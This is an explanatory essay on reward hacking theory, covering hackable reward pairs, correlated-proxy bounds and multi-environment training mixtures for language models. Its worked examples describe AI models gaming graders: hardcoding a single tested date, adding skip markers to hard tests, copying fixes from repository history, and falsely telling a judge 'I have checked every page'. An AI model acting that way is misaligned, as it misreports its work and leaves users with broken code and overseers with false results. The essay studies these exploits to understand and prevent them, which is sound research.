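# Single-Environment Hackability Theory and Reward Hacking That Spreads Across Tasks

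## Reward hacking and training on many environments

Reward hacking happens when a system that learns by maximising a score finds a way to raise the score while getting worse at the task the score is meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions two classic examples that predate chatbots. In one, a boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. In the other, an evolved circuit picks up signals from oscillators in nearby computers instead of producing its own. The paper also gives a human example, in which universities reject their best applicants to look selective. It provided the first formal definition of reward hacking, which covers one task with one score. Language models now train on many tasks at once, each scored in its own way, and a habit that raises the score on one task may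 also appear on another.

### One coding task as a decision problem

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored higher. The theory describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has six parts. In one small programming task, for example, a language model has to fix a function that reads dates but wrongly rejects 29 February 2024. The model gets a copy of the software repository containing the function, a command line, and a user's bug report quoting that date.

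- A state is everything that bears on what can happen next: here, the files as they stand and the record of the session so far.
- An action is a move open to the model, such as opening a file, editing a line, running a test or submitting the work.
- The transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. In this task the computer supplies it, by doing what the command says.
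- The initial state distribution fixes where an attempt begins: the untouched repository and the bug report.
- The reward function attaches a number to each step. Here it is zero until the model submits, then 1 if the fix passes a set of tests that the model cannot see, and 0 if it fails any of them.
- The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive late. At γ = 1 a late pass counts as much as an early one.

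A policy π assigns a probability to every action in every state. A language model with fixed weights is a policy. A trajectory (also called a "rollout" or "episode") is one attempt from start to submission, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. The value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return. With the reward above and γ = 1, J(π) is the probability that the hidden tests pass.

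Training in practice works much like this. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes the training recipes of its Nemotron models. In the software environment of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), each attempt takes place in a sealed container that holds the repository. The model works until it has a patch, which is then run against the real tests for a reward of 0 or 1. The larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) had up to 200 turns per attempt.

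### The reward that designers want and the reward they can compute

The people training the date-fixing model want a function that reads dates correctly, which is the true reward. The tests are a proxy reward, an imperfect substitute that a computer can calculate. Mehta and Chen (2026) describe the usual test format in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, drawing on their work at the data vendor Surge AI. Some hidden tests fail before the fix and must pass after it, while others already pass and must keep passing.

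Suppose the only test of the first kind checks the date in the bug report. One policy tries to repair the faulty leap-year rule and succeeds in 70% of attempts. Another leaves the rule broken and adds a line that returns the right answer for the exact text "29 February 2024", which passes the test in 95% of attempts. The average proxy rewards are 0.70 for the first policy and 0.95 for the second. If a function that still fails on all other leap days is worth nothing, the average true rewards are 0.70 and 0. The second policy is an exploit because it scores high on the proxy and low on the true reward. Since a change of policy can raise one reward and lower the other, the two rewards form what Skalse and colleagues call a hackable pair.

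*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward for a given output. It also defines a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true reward's ordering. The second test is more useful here because the order in which the two rewards rank policies is what matters. A proxy that scored every possible patch half a point too low would show a gap on every patch but still rank the patches correctly.

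Some exploits are harder to classify. The repository's history may contain the real fix, written later by a human programmer, and a model can copy it. The copied code works, so this isn't reward hacking if the true reward depends only on working code. But the designers wanted a model that can repair bugs, so their true reward must also depend on how the model produced the patch, which the tests can't check. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA's engineers physically deleted every later commit from the container and blocked the commands that could fetch the history over the network.

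### Many environments and many graders

A language model first learns to predict text, then learns to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually follows, and it acts on everything the model writes, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer.

The model makes several attempts at the same task, and in Mehta and Chen's version each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes the words of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the words of those with a negative advantage less likely. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* used 16 attempts per task. If one of the 16 passes the date tests, Mehta and Chen's rule gives it an advantage of 15/16 and each of the others −1/16. The passing attempt gets the same advantage whether it repaired the leap-year rule or wrote in the one date. Mehta and Chen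 also drop any group in which all attempts earn the same reward, because it provides no training signal. So when the model cannot yet do a task honestly, a single exploit may provide the only training signal for that task.

An environment is a task with its instructions, the actions available to the model, and a grader, meaning whatever produces the training reward. Engineers treat environments as interchangeable. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), they serve the same role as data sets in supervised fine-tuning, and developers can write, test and version them separately from the training code, which makes it easy to add more. *RLVE* (2025) offers 400 environments with automatic checkers and holds back 50 for testing. Its training collections grow from one environment, multiplication, to 4, then 16, then 256.

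NVIDIA used to train on different kinds of task in separate stages, but with *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) it began training on all of them simultaneously. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* covers terminal use, office work, software engineering, search, mathematics, science, safety, chat, instruction following and several other kinds of task in one stage. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the training system sends each sample to the checker or reward model for its environment, so a single model is trained on rewards from many graders.

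Mehta and Chen note that most published recipes train on a mixture of tasks, which hides what each part contributes. They therefore trained five separate copies of a model, one on each of five sets of tasks. Their list of these sets gives a fair idea of what graders look like.

| Task | Grader | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Change a software repository on request | Hidden tests | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 |
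| Answer one request with many constraints | AI judge with a rubric | Share of criteria met, with a bonus for meeting all |
| Carry out a request inside a simulated company | AI judge with requirements and prohibitions | Share of requirements met; zero or below after a forbidden change |
| Read values off a professional chart | AI judge with an expert's answer | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
| Answer a question about a PDF | AI judge with a rubric | Share of criteria met, with a bonus for meeting all |

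The reward is (c + 0.5a)/1.5, where c is the share of criteria met and a, the bonus term, is 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets nine criteria out of ten earns 0.6, and meeting the tenth raises the reward to 1. That last criterion is worth six times as much as any of the others, and the answer earns the same reward whether it meets the criterion or only convinces the judge that it does. The judge is instructed not to treat a response's own claim to have met a criterion as evidence, which guards against one obvious exploit.

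Different kinds of graders tend to fail in different ways. A reward model is a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. According to Wang and colleagues, it picks up whatever correlated with approval in its training data, including length and an authoritative tone. An AI judge has the blind spots of the model it runs on. Tests and checkers are narrow, even though they seem objective, because they check the outcome and not how the model reached it.

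NVIDIA found that as the number of environments grows, each one supplies only a few samples to any batch and its training signal weakens. So for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, it supplemented the single mixed stage by training more than ten specialist models and having the main model imitate their word-by-word probabilities on its own attempts. The imitation step needs no grader, but the main model would presumably learn the specialists' exploits along with their skills.

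### Four things that are easy to confuse

Reward hacking in one environment takes only a flawed grader and a policy that profits from the flaw. It does not take any thought about rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that always adds a "skip" marker to difficult tests. The test program passes over them and reports no failures. The model may have no more behind this than a reflex: hard test, add marker. (The reflex should earn nothing in Mehta and Chen's software tasks, where the hidden tests run in a fresh copy of the system.)

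Exploit transfer is an increase in exploiting in environments a model did not train on, caused by its training in others. Suppose the test-skipping model is given questions about PDFs, which it has never trained on, and starts to write "I have checked every page" when it has not, because this sways the judge. That counts as transfer only if a copy without the coding training does it less. Wang and colleagues review several experiments that report such transfer, and interpret them as the growth of a general habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards. Transfer alone is not enough to support that interpretation, because a model without a general habit could still carry over one trick that works in many environments. For example, the skip marker will work in any other repository that uses the same test program and leaves the model's edits in place.

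Behaviour can transfer between environments. Mehta and Chen's document-trained model had no practice with office software, yet its pass rate on AutomationBench, which tests the use of such software, was 8 percentage points higher than the base model's. It also broke at least one rule in 40.0% of tasks, compared with 34.7% for the base model. Breaking rules lowers the score on AutomationBench, so this is not exploit transfer, but training under one grader did change the model's conduct under another, partly for the worse. The software-trained model showed no measurable gain on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark much closer to its training, so similarity of subject is a poor guide to what will transfer.

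Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it represents the grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In their example, a model late in training is asked for a random odd number, next to a stray block of data indicating that a "grader" rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number, and answers 4. The definition leaves open whether the model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim.

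A reward-seeker can behave very well. If the date task has thorough tests that cover many leap days, the surest way to get the reward is to fix the rule, so a reward-seeker will fix it. How well it behaves depends on how good the grader is, or how good it believes the grader to be. Højmark and colleagues therefore argue that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other, though they expect models with sophisticated and general hacks to be reward-seekers more often. They also distinguish reward-seeking from metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, a model might reason at length about who is checking its work and then ignore the checker's preferences.

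Goal misgeneralization can occur even when nothing is wrong with the reward. The standard case is CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin. The reward is 1 for getting the coin and 0 otherwise (*CoinRun*, 2023), which is what the designers want. During training, the coin is at the far right. When *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right. More varied training helps. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

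Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking, which blurs a practical difference, because the two need different fixes. Better tests would stop the date exploit from earning reward. The coin reward was already correct, so the levels had to change instead. The two ideas overlap in the case of a reward-seeker. If every grader in training were perfect, a model that aims to do the task and a model that aims for the grader's approval would earn the same reward, and they would behave differently only where grading is absent or mistaken. On that description, reward-seeking is itself a misgeneralized goal, because the model pursues the grader's approval instead of the task, much as the agent in the coin example pursued the right-hand wall instead of the coin.

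The formal results on reward hacking cover whether, in one environment with one true reward and one proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In the date task such a change exists, and we can point to the line of code that makes it. People worry that a model trained on many environments might be rewarded for hard-coding one date and later mislead a judge about a PDF. The two rewards in the date task contain nothing about PDFs, and whether the model misleads the judge depends on what it carries from the first environment to the second. How much can we learn about that from a theory of two rewards in one environment?

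## What the theorems say about one environment

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They began with an easier question: could optimising it ever make things worse? They assume nothing about how training moves from one policy to the next, because training is erratic and often settles well short of the highest score. They ask only whether a bad move exists. Formally, two reward functions are a hackable pair, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

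J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If the set contains no such policies, the rewards are unhackable.

### A cleaning robot

The paper's example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The table lists the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

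| True reward | Proxy | Verdict | Policies that settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable | None disagree |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable | Attic alone: proxy 1, true 1. Bedroom and kitchen: proxy 0, true 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable | None disagree |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable | Attic and bedroom: proxy 2, true 2.5. Kitchen alone: proxy 1, true 3 |

Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is harmless because one unrewarded room can at most cancel out one rewarded room. Leaving out two rooms is not harmless, because together they are worth more than the attic. The designers took the same kind of shortcut both times, and they cannot tell from the shortcut alone which one is safe.

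Whether a proxy is hackable also depends on which policies the robot can follow. So far, it either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean a room, and take the harmless proxy from the top row. One policy cleans the attic and the bedroom and skips the kitchen, for a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 2. Another cleans the attic and the kitchen every time and the bedroom 99 times in 100, for an average proxy return of 1.99 and an average true return of 2.99. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher, so the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair, even though both policies are within 0.01 of the best possible proxy return.

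### Visit counts

The general results rest on a way of turning policies into points in space. The visit count of a state and action, F(s, a), is the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ for each step. A policy's return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. This is just the usual return with the terms in a different order. Instead of adding up rewards step by step, one counts how often each situation occurs and multiplies by what it pays.

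In the date-fixing task, suppose a policy runs the tests three times per attempt on average and submits a passing patch in 70% of attempts. A reward of 1 for passing and −0.05 for each test run gives it a return of 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 (with γ = 1). If the penalty per test run doubles, we can calculate the new return, 0.40, without running the policy again, because the visit counts depend only on the policy and the environment. The reward only sets the weight on each count. Return is therefore linear in the visit counts, and policies with the same return under a given reward lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts.

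### Almost every proxy is hackable on a large policy set

A pair of rewards is unhackable if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. Theorem 1 shows that these are the only unhackable pairs when the policy set is large enough to contain an open set. A set of policies is open if every small enough change to the action probabilities of any policy in it gives another policy in the set.

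A mixing argument makes it plausible that two non-trivial rewards, R₁ and R₂, must rank all policies the same way if they are unhackable. If they are unhackable, some policy must be the best under both rewards, and another the worst under both. Consider a mixture that picks one of these two policies before the episode, the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy therefore has the same R₁ return as the mixture at λ = α and the same R₂ return as the mixture at λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them has a higher return than the policy on one reward and a lower return on the other, which makes the pair hackable. So α must equal β for every policy, and both rewards rank the policies by that number.

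In the robot example, the true reward is 1, 1, 1 and the proxy is 1, 1, 0. The best policy cleans the whole house and the worst cleans nothing. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1 out of 3, so α = 1/3, and a proxy return of 0, so β = 0. The midpoint of α and β is 1/6. A robot that cleans the whole house with probability 1/6, and otherwise cleans nothing, has a higher proxy return than the kitchen-only robot (1/3 versus 0) but a lower true return (1/2 versus 1).

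These mixtures need a policy that remembers how the coin landed, which a stationary policy can't do because it chooses from the current state alone. In a hallway, picking a direction at the start and sticking to it is very different from picking one at random at every step. Skalse and colleagues therefore prove the stationary case with visit counts. They show that an open set of policies is also open in visit-count space, so a short step in any direction from a point in the set stays inside it. Each point lies on two flat surfaces, one of equal R₁ return and one of equal R₂ return. If the surfaces cross at an angle, a short step in some direction raises one return and lowers the other. An unhackable pair doesn't allow this, so its surfaces must coincide at that point, and because return is linear, they then coincide everywhere.

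The theorem still holds if we consider only sensible policies, whether these are all the policies within any fixed margin of the best return or all those that are nearly deterministic in every state. The paper concludes that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when treated as a proxy for everything people care about. It recommends limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking the resulting policy before deployment.

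The theorem does not strictly cover language models. A network's policies can vary in at most as many independent directions as it has weights, and the possible records of a long coding session vastly outnumber the weights of any model. The policies a network can represent therefore contain no open set of policies. An infinite set of this kind may or may not allow a non-trivial unhackable pair, and the paper gives one example that does and one where the same attempt fails. A proxy can still be hackable where the theorem does not apply. In the date task, two policies were enough to show that the pair is hackable.

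### Finite policy sets and a correction

Unhackability is less restrictive on finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, which is finite because the theory assumes finitely many states and actions. By Theorem 2 in its original form, for any reward R₁ and any finite set with at least two policies whose visit counts differ, there is a non-trivial R₂ that is unhackable with respect to R₁ but not equivalent to it.

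The proof gradually turns R₁ into its opposite, −R₁. Every strict preference between two policies has to reverse along the way, passing through a tie first. R₂ is the reward at the point where the first tie appears. No preference has reversed yet, so R₁ and R₂ are an unhackable pair. At least one strict preference has become a tie, so the two rewards aren't equivalent.

This fails if all the policies become tied at the same moment, because R₂ is then trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the theory to planning with inaccurate simulators, points out that this always happens when the visit counts are collinear, meaning they all lie on one straight line. For example, three robots that clean only the attic, with probabilities 0, ½ and 1, rank in one order if the attic's reward is positive and in the opposite order if it is negative. If the reward is zero, all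 three tie, so no reward can tie only two of them. A set of two policies, the smallest case the original wording allowed, is also a counterexample, because two points always lie on a line.

The corrected theorem therefore requires visit counts that are not collinear. Three robots that clean only the attic, only the bedroom and only the kitchen meet this condition. If the rooms are truly worth 3, 2 and 1, a proxy of 3, 1 and 1 ties the bedroom with the kitchen, keeps the attic on top and reverses no rankings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the correction as minor, and it is, since the visit counts of a realistic set of policies will rarely fall on a line. A more serious limitation is that the theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists. The proof derives that proxy from the true reward, which the designers couldn't write down.

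Skalse and colleagues call a proxy R₂ a simplification of the true reward R₁ if it turns at least one strict preference into a tie, keeps every existing tie and reverses no preference. Rewarding each room equally is a simplification when the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. Leaving out the kitchen when all rooms are worth 1 is not a simplification, because the true reward ties the attic with the kitchen and the proxy breaks that tie. This proxy is still unhackable for a robot that cannot randomize. Some rewards have no non-trivial simplification, even when only deterministic policies are considered.

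### Whether the definition is too strict

A pair of reward functions is hackable if they disagree even once anywhere in the policy set, by any amount and in either direction. The authors concede that this is "arguably too strict". Because the definition is symmetric, it also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make the dishwashing reward hackable, though nobody expects training on dishes to produce such a robot. The authors also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

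They suggest two ways to relax it. One is to weight disagreements by how likely training is to run into them, which requires a theory of what training finds. The other is to ignore a disagreement unless the true returns differ by more than some margin ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also uses a margin, for inaccurate simulators, but requires both the true and the proxy returns to differ by more than ε. The coin-tossing robot has true returns of 2 and 2.99 and proxy returns of 2 and 1.99, so with ε = 0.05 it still counts if only the true returns must differ by that much, but not if both must. I am wary of the double margin for rewards, since training may well raise the proxy return by 0.01 even when that greatly lowers the true return.

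### Falling below a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. The definition uses a reference policy because designers choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour and picking a score that tracks what they want under it. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, for some r above 0, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

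In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars influence a stream of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, the two rise and fall together. But when the cars optimise the proxy, they block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows quickly while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

The definition comes with a guarantee. Let ΔT be the policy's gain in true return over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy, and let ΔP be the same for the proxy. Then

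ΔT ≥ (1/r) × (ΔP − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The χ² (chi-squared) term measures how far the new policy's visit counts have moved from the reference policy's, after rescaling both sets of counts to add up to 1. To compute it, one squares the new policy's share of visits to each state-action pair, divides by the reference policy's share, adds up the results over all pairs, and subtracts 1. χ² becomes very large when the new policy often does something that the reference policy rarely does. The guarantee applies only if the reference policy also visits every state-action pair that the new policy visits.

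Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more pessimistic approach. The true reward could be any function with the right correlation, so they look for the policy that does best under the worst of them. They solve for that worst reward exactly and get a similar bound:

ΔT ≥ r × ΔP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − ΔP²).

The subtraction of ΔP² means that a policy pays no penalty for the part of its movement that the proxy gain already accounts for.

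The date task shows how useful these bounds are. Suppose each attempt is a single choice among three kinds of patch, and the reference model repairs the leap-year rule in 60% of attempts, hardcodes the one tested date in 2%, and submits a broken patch in 38%. Its average proxy reward is 0.62 and its average true reward is 0.60, with a correlation of about 0.96 between the two rewards. The table compares two policies that training might produce, with the bounds converted back into units of reward.

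| New policy | Change in proxy | Change in true reward | Lower bound (2024) | Lower bound (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs 75%, writes in the date 2%, fails 23% | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.14 |
| Always writes in the date | +0.38 | −0.60 | −0.62 | −0.60 |

Both bounds certify the honest improvement and give no assurance about the exploit, as they should. Now suppose that the reference policy never writes in the date. The two rewards then agree on everything it does, so their correlation is 1, yet the exploit still earns the full proxy reward. The bounds no longer cover the exploit, because the reference policy never produces it. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward can be for such behaviour.

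A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in theory the guarantee would usually cover the exploit. Measuring r is harder, because people would have to judge the true quality of a sample of the reference model's attempts. If the exploit were too rare to appear in that sample, the proxy would look better than it is.

The bound also suggests a training method: maximise the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world, along with a version for chatbots. In the traffic simulation, the reference policy had a true return of about −2,280. Unrestricted training on the proxy lowered it to −57,380, while training with the penalty raised it to −1,150, compared with −930 for training directly on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the penalty recovered much less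 of the possible gain. The best return with a χ² penalty was about −10.7, compared with −12.3 for the reference policy and −2.7 for training on the true reward.

These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which would be hard for a designer to pick without seeing the true reward. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and the authors found that training could exploit that model too. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in all their environments. Their method optimises the worst case directly, so this is less surprising than their finding that average returns were also higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations.

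For long tasks, the penalty on visit counts has an advantage over the usual one, which compares the two policies' choices state by state. In the insulin simulation, slightly smaller doses look almost normal at each step, but together they push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, which the visit counts reflect. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but a coding model with 200 turns is closer to the insulin case.

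### How bad is the policy that training reaches?

Hackability doesn't determine whether the policy that training actually produces is any good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this objection in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* and also criticize the reference policy. Designers can choose it freely, so a policy that falls below an excellent reference may still be useful. A single threshold also treats a policy that falls just short the same as one that does enormous damage.

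They propose two fixed points instead. Baseline value is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it is harmful. Orthogonal value is the expected true return of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, its states come from the distribution with the shortest computer program, independently of the true reward. In the building game Minecraft, one such simple distribution fills the world with random blocks, and whatever city the players had built is gone. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

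V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

The worked example is a 48-by-48 grid with one good location and one bad location, both placed at random. People have already moved the world close to the good location and keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable start and 3.7 from further progress. The orthogonal value is 0, because the good and bad locations cancel out on average. An agent that achieves 3.9 has removed half the value people would otherwise have had, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic.

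The date exploit shows how much the definitions differ. It makes the pair of rewards hackable, and it is reward hacking by the correlated-proxy definition because the reference model repaired the rule in 60% of attempts and the exploit never does. But if nobody would otherwise have touched the function, the exploit leaves it about as broken as before, so performance isn't below baseline, though a user who now believes the bug is gone might disagree. The baseline gives a better sense of the stakes, but it only measures how bad an outcome is and doesn't predict which proxies lead to bad outcomes. The argument that orthogonal value amounts to a catastrophe in Minecraft is also informal.

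### What the definitions leave out

The definition of hackability compares pairs of policies under two rewards, with one transition function and one distribution of starting states. The correlated-proxy definition adds a reference policy, and the 2026 bound adds a set of possible true rewards for the same proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares two transition functions, but they describe a simulator and the reality it imitates, with the same reward for both. It proves that on any policy set containing an open set, two transition functions that rank policies differently are exploitable unless one is trivial. Marklund and colleagues average over possible worlds and preferences to represent a designer's uncertainty about a single deployment.

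The definition of a hackable pair does not include a learner, so a policy that training would find within an hour counts the same as one it would never find. Any prompt is just part of the state, so the theory does not treat a model that reads its instructions and works out how someone will grade it as a special case. The definition also covers only one environment, although one can combine several into a single decision problem by drawing one at random at the start of each episode.

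The last omission matters most for exploit transfer. If training on the date task leads a model to mislead the judge about PDFs, the two rewards for PDF questions are as hackable as they were before. Training changed the model's policy, but hackability depends on the rewards, the environment and the set of available policies, not on which of those policies the model follows.

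## A mixture of environments as one decision problem

Drawing an environment at random at the start of each episode turns any collection of environments into one decision problem, so the theory of a single problem applies to the whole collection. The theory's conclusions depend heavily on whether the model can choose its behavior separately in each environment and whether it can tell which one it is in.

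### Stacking the environments

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) was motivated by websites, where visitors behave differently depending on age, location and other traits that stay fixed during a visit. It calls these traits the context. A contextual MDP consists of a set of contexts, a set of states and a set of actions that all contexts share, and a function that gives each context its own transition probabilities, rewards and initial states. Sharing states and actions suits language models, whose states and actions are all text.

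For a model in training, the context is the environment. Hallak and colleagues allow the context to be chosen in any way, even by an adversary, but a mixture draws environment i with a fixed probability w_i. Adding the label i to the state turns the mixture into an ordinary MDP. An episode starts in state (i, s) with probability w_i times the probability that environment i starts in s, and the label stays fixed until the episode ends.

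No action leads from one label to another, so the states form separate blocks, which Hallak and colleagues describe as unconnected chains. The visit counts form blocks too. If F_i(s, a) is the visit count within environment i, the visit count in the mixture is

F((i, s), a) = w_i × F_i(s, a),

and the returns add up:

J(π) = Σ w_i × J_i(π_i),

where π_i is what the policy does in environment i. Suppose three quarters of the episodes are date tasks and one quarter are PDF questions. A model that passes the date tests 70% of the time and earns 0.6 on the average PDF question has a return of 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.675. If it runs the tests three times per date task, it runs them 2.25 times per episode of the mixture.

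Hallak and colleagues consider this merger a poor way to learn because it produces one very large problem. If the learner can see which of K contexts it is in, it can learn K separate, small models instead. But the merger is convenient for the theory of reward hacking because return is still linear in the visit counts.

### A flaw in one environment is a flaw in the mixture

We assume for now that the model can act independently in each environment, so any behaviour in one can be combined with any behaviour in the others. Neither Hallak and colleagues nor Skalse and colleagues discuss hackability in mixtures, so the results below are derivations from their definitions, not published theorems.

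If the true reward and the proxy are a hackable pair in one environment, they are also hackable in any mixture that gives that environment positive weight. The proof takes two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders in that environment and gives both the same behaviour in every other environment. The other terms in the sum are then equal for both policies, so the rewards still rank them in opposite orders.

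For example, switching from the honest repair to the hard-coded date raises the date task's proxy return by 0.25 and lowers its true return by 0.70. If the date task is one of 400 equally likely environments, the same switch raises the mixture's proxy return by about 0.0006 and lowers its true return by about 0.0018. The pair is still hackable, but anyone who ignores disagreements below some margin ε would have to set that margin separately for each environment, because a margin of 0.05 on the whole mixture would hide a total failure in any one of the 400.

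### Graders that pay on different scales

A mixture can also be hackable when every environment in it is unhackable. Take two equally likely environments, A and B. The proxy equals the true reward in A and is ten times the true reward in B, so within each environment the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Now compare two policies across the mixture:

| Policy | True return in A | True return in B | True return of the mixture | Proxy return of the mixture |
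|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slightly good at B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The proxy puts the second policy on top, although it is worth a fifth as much.

The same thing happens whenever the scales differ. Suppose each unit of true return adds a units of proxy return in A and b units in B, with b > a. A policy change that raises the mixture's true return by y through A and lowers it by x through B is an improvement if y > x, but it lowers the proxy return if a × y < b × x. Both conditions hold when x < y < (b/a) × x, and if the model can vary its behaviour smoothly, some change will fall in that range. A mixture of unhackable environments is therefore unhackable only if all its graders add the same amount of proxy return per unit of true return (leaving aside environments where one of the rewards is trivial). This agrees with Theorem 1, which allows only equivalent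 or trivial pairs on a large policy set.

Sampling rates have the same effect as scales, because each environment's weight multiplies its reward. If the designers care equally about A and B but training draws B ten times as often, the effect is the same as multiplying B's reward by ten. So even perfect graders can give a hackable pair when the training mixture doesn't match the designers' priorities.

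If the model can act independently in each environment, the best policy is the same under both rewards. The total return is then a sum of independent terms, so it is largest when each term is largest, and multiplying a term by ten doesn't change which behaviour makes it largest. In the example, the "slightly good at B" policy beats "good at A" on the proxy, but a policy that is good at A and slightly good at B beats both, with a proxy return of 1.5 and a true return of 0.6. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) also rely on this separation in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They pool many levels of a game into one environment and let the policy see the level. A policy's shortfall from the best policy for the whole pool then equals its average shortfall from the best policy for each level.

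A language model uses one set of parameters in every environment rather than a separate policy for each, so a change that helps in B can hurt in A. Suppose a network devotes a share t of its capacity to B and the rest to A, and earns a true return of 1 − t in A and 0.2t in B. The true return of the mixture is ½(1 − 0.8t), which is highest at t = 0. The proxy return is ½(1 + t), which is highest at t = 1. Maximising the proxy return therefore gives a true return of 0.1 when 0.5 was available, even though each grader ranks policies correctly within its own environment.

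Putting all rewards on one scale may not remove the problem. Mehta and Chen subtract the group's average reward, so a grader that gives rewards ten times as large produces advantages ten times as large. Other methods also divide by the spread of rewards within the group, which cancels the scale. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) used such a method in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* and found that tasks still had very unequal influence on the shared parameters.

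They trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, drawing every task equally often, and measured each task's gradient, meaning the direction and size of the parameter change it calls for. One mixture contained programming, number puzzles, mathematics and questions about financial tables. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared size of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient, yet the increase in programming reward was among the smallest. In a second mixture, of three kinds of mathematics, the squared size of the basic arithmetic gradient was up to 33 times that of the others, and it remained the largest after the model had stopped improving much at arithmetic. The gradient itself was therefore up to about 5.7 times as large (√33), which is like training on arithmetic with a learning rate 5.7 times as high.

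Wu and colleagues could not explain the gap by rewards, advantages or the length of prompts and answers. They also tried drawing tasks more often when their gradients were larger, which lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons. Although their models are small, the results suggest that equal scales and equal sampling do not give environments equal weight in training. An exploit in a task with large gradients might therefore shape the shared parameters more than an equally rewarded exploit in another task, but they did not study flawed graders, so this is untested.

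### A correlation that hides the flaw

Pooling environments can also make a bad proxy look good. Laidlaw and colleagues judge a proxy by its correlation with the true reward over what a reference policy does. In a mixture, the reference policy's behaviour comes from many environments, and differences between them can swamp the differences within each. Here is a small constructed case, with two equally likely environments and two actions in each:

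| Environment | Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 0 | 1 |
| A | Right | 1 | 0 |
| B | Left | 10 | 11 |
| B | Right | 11 | 10 |

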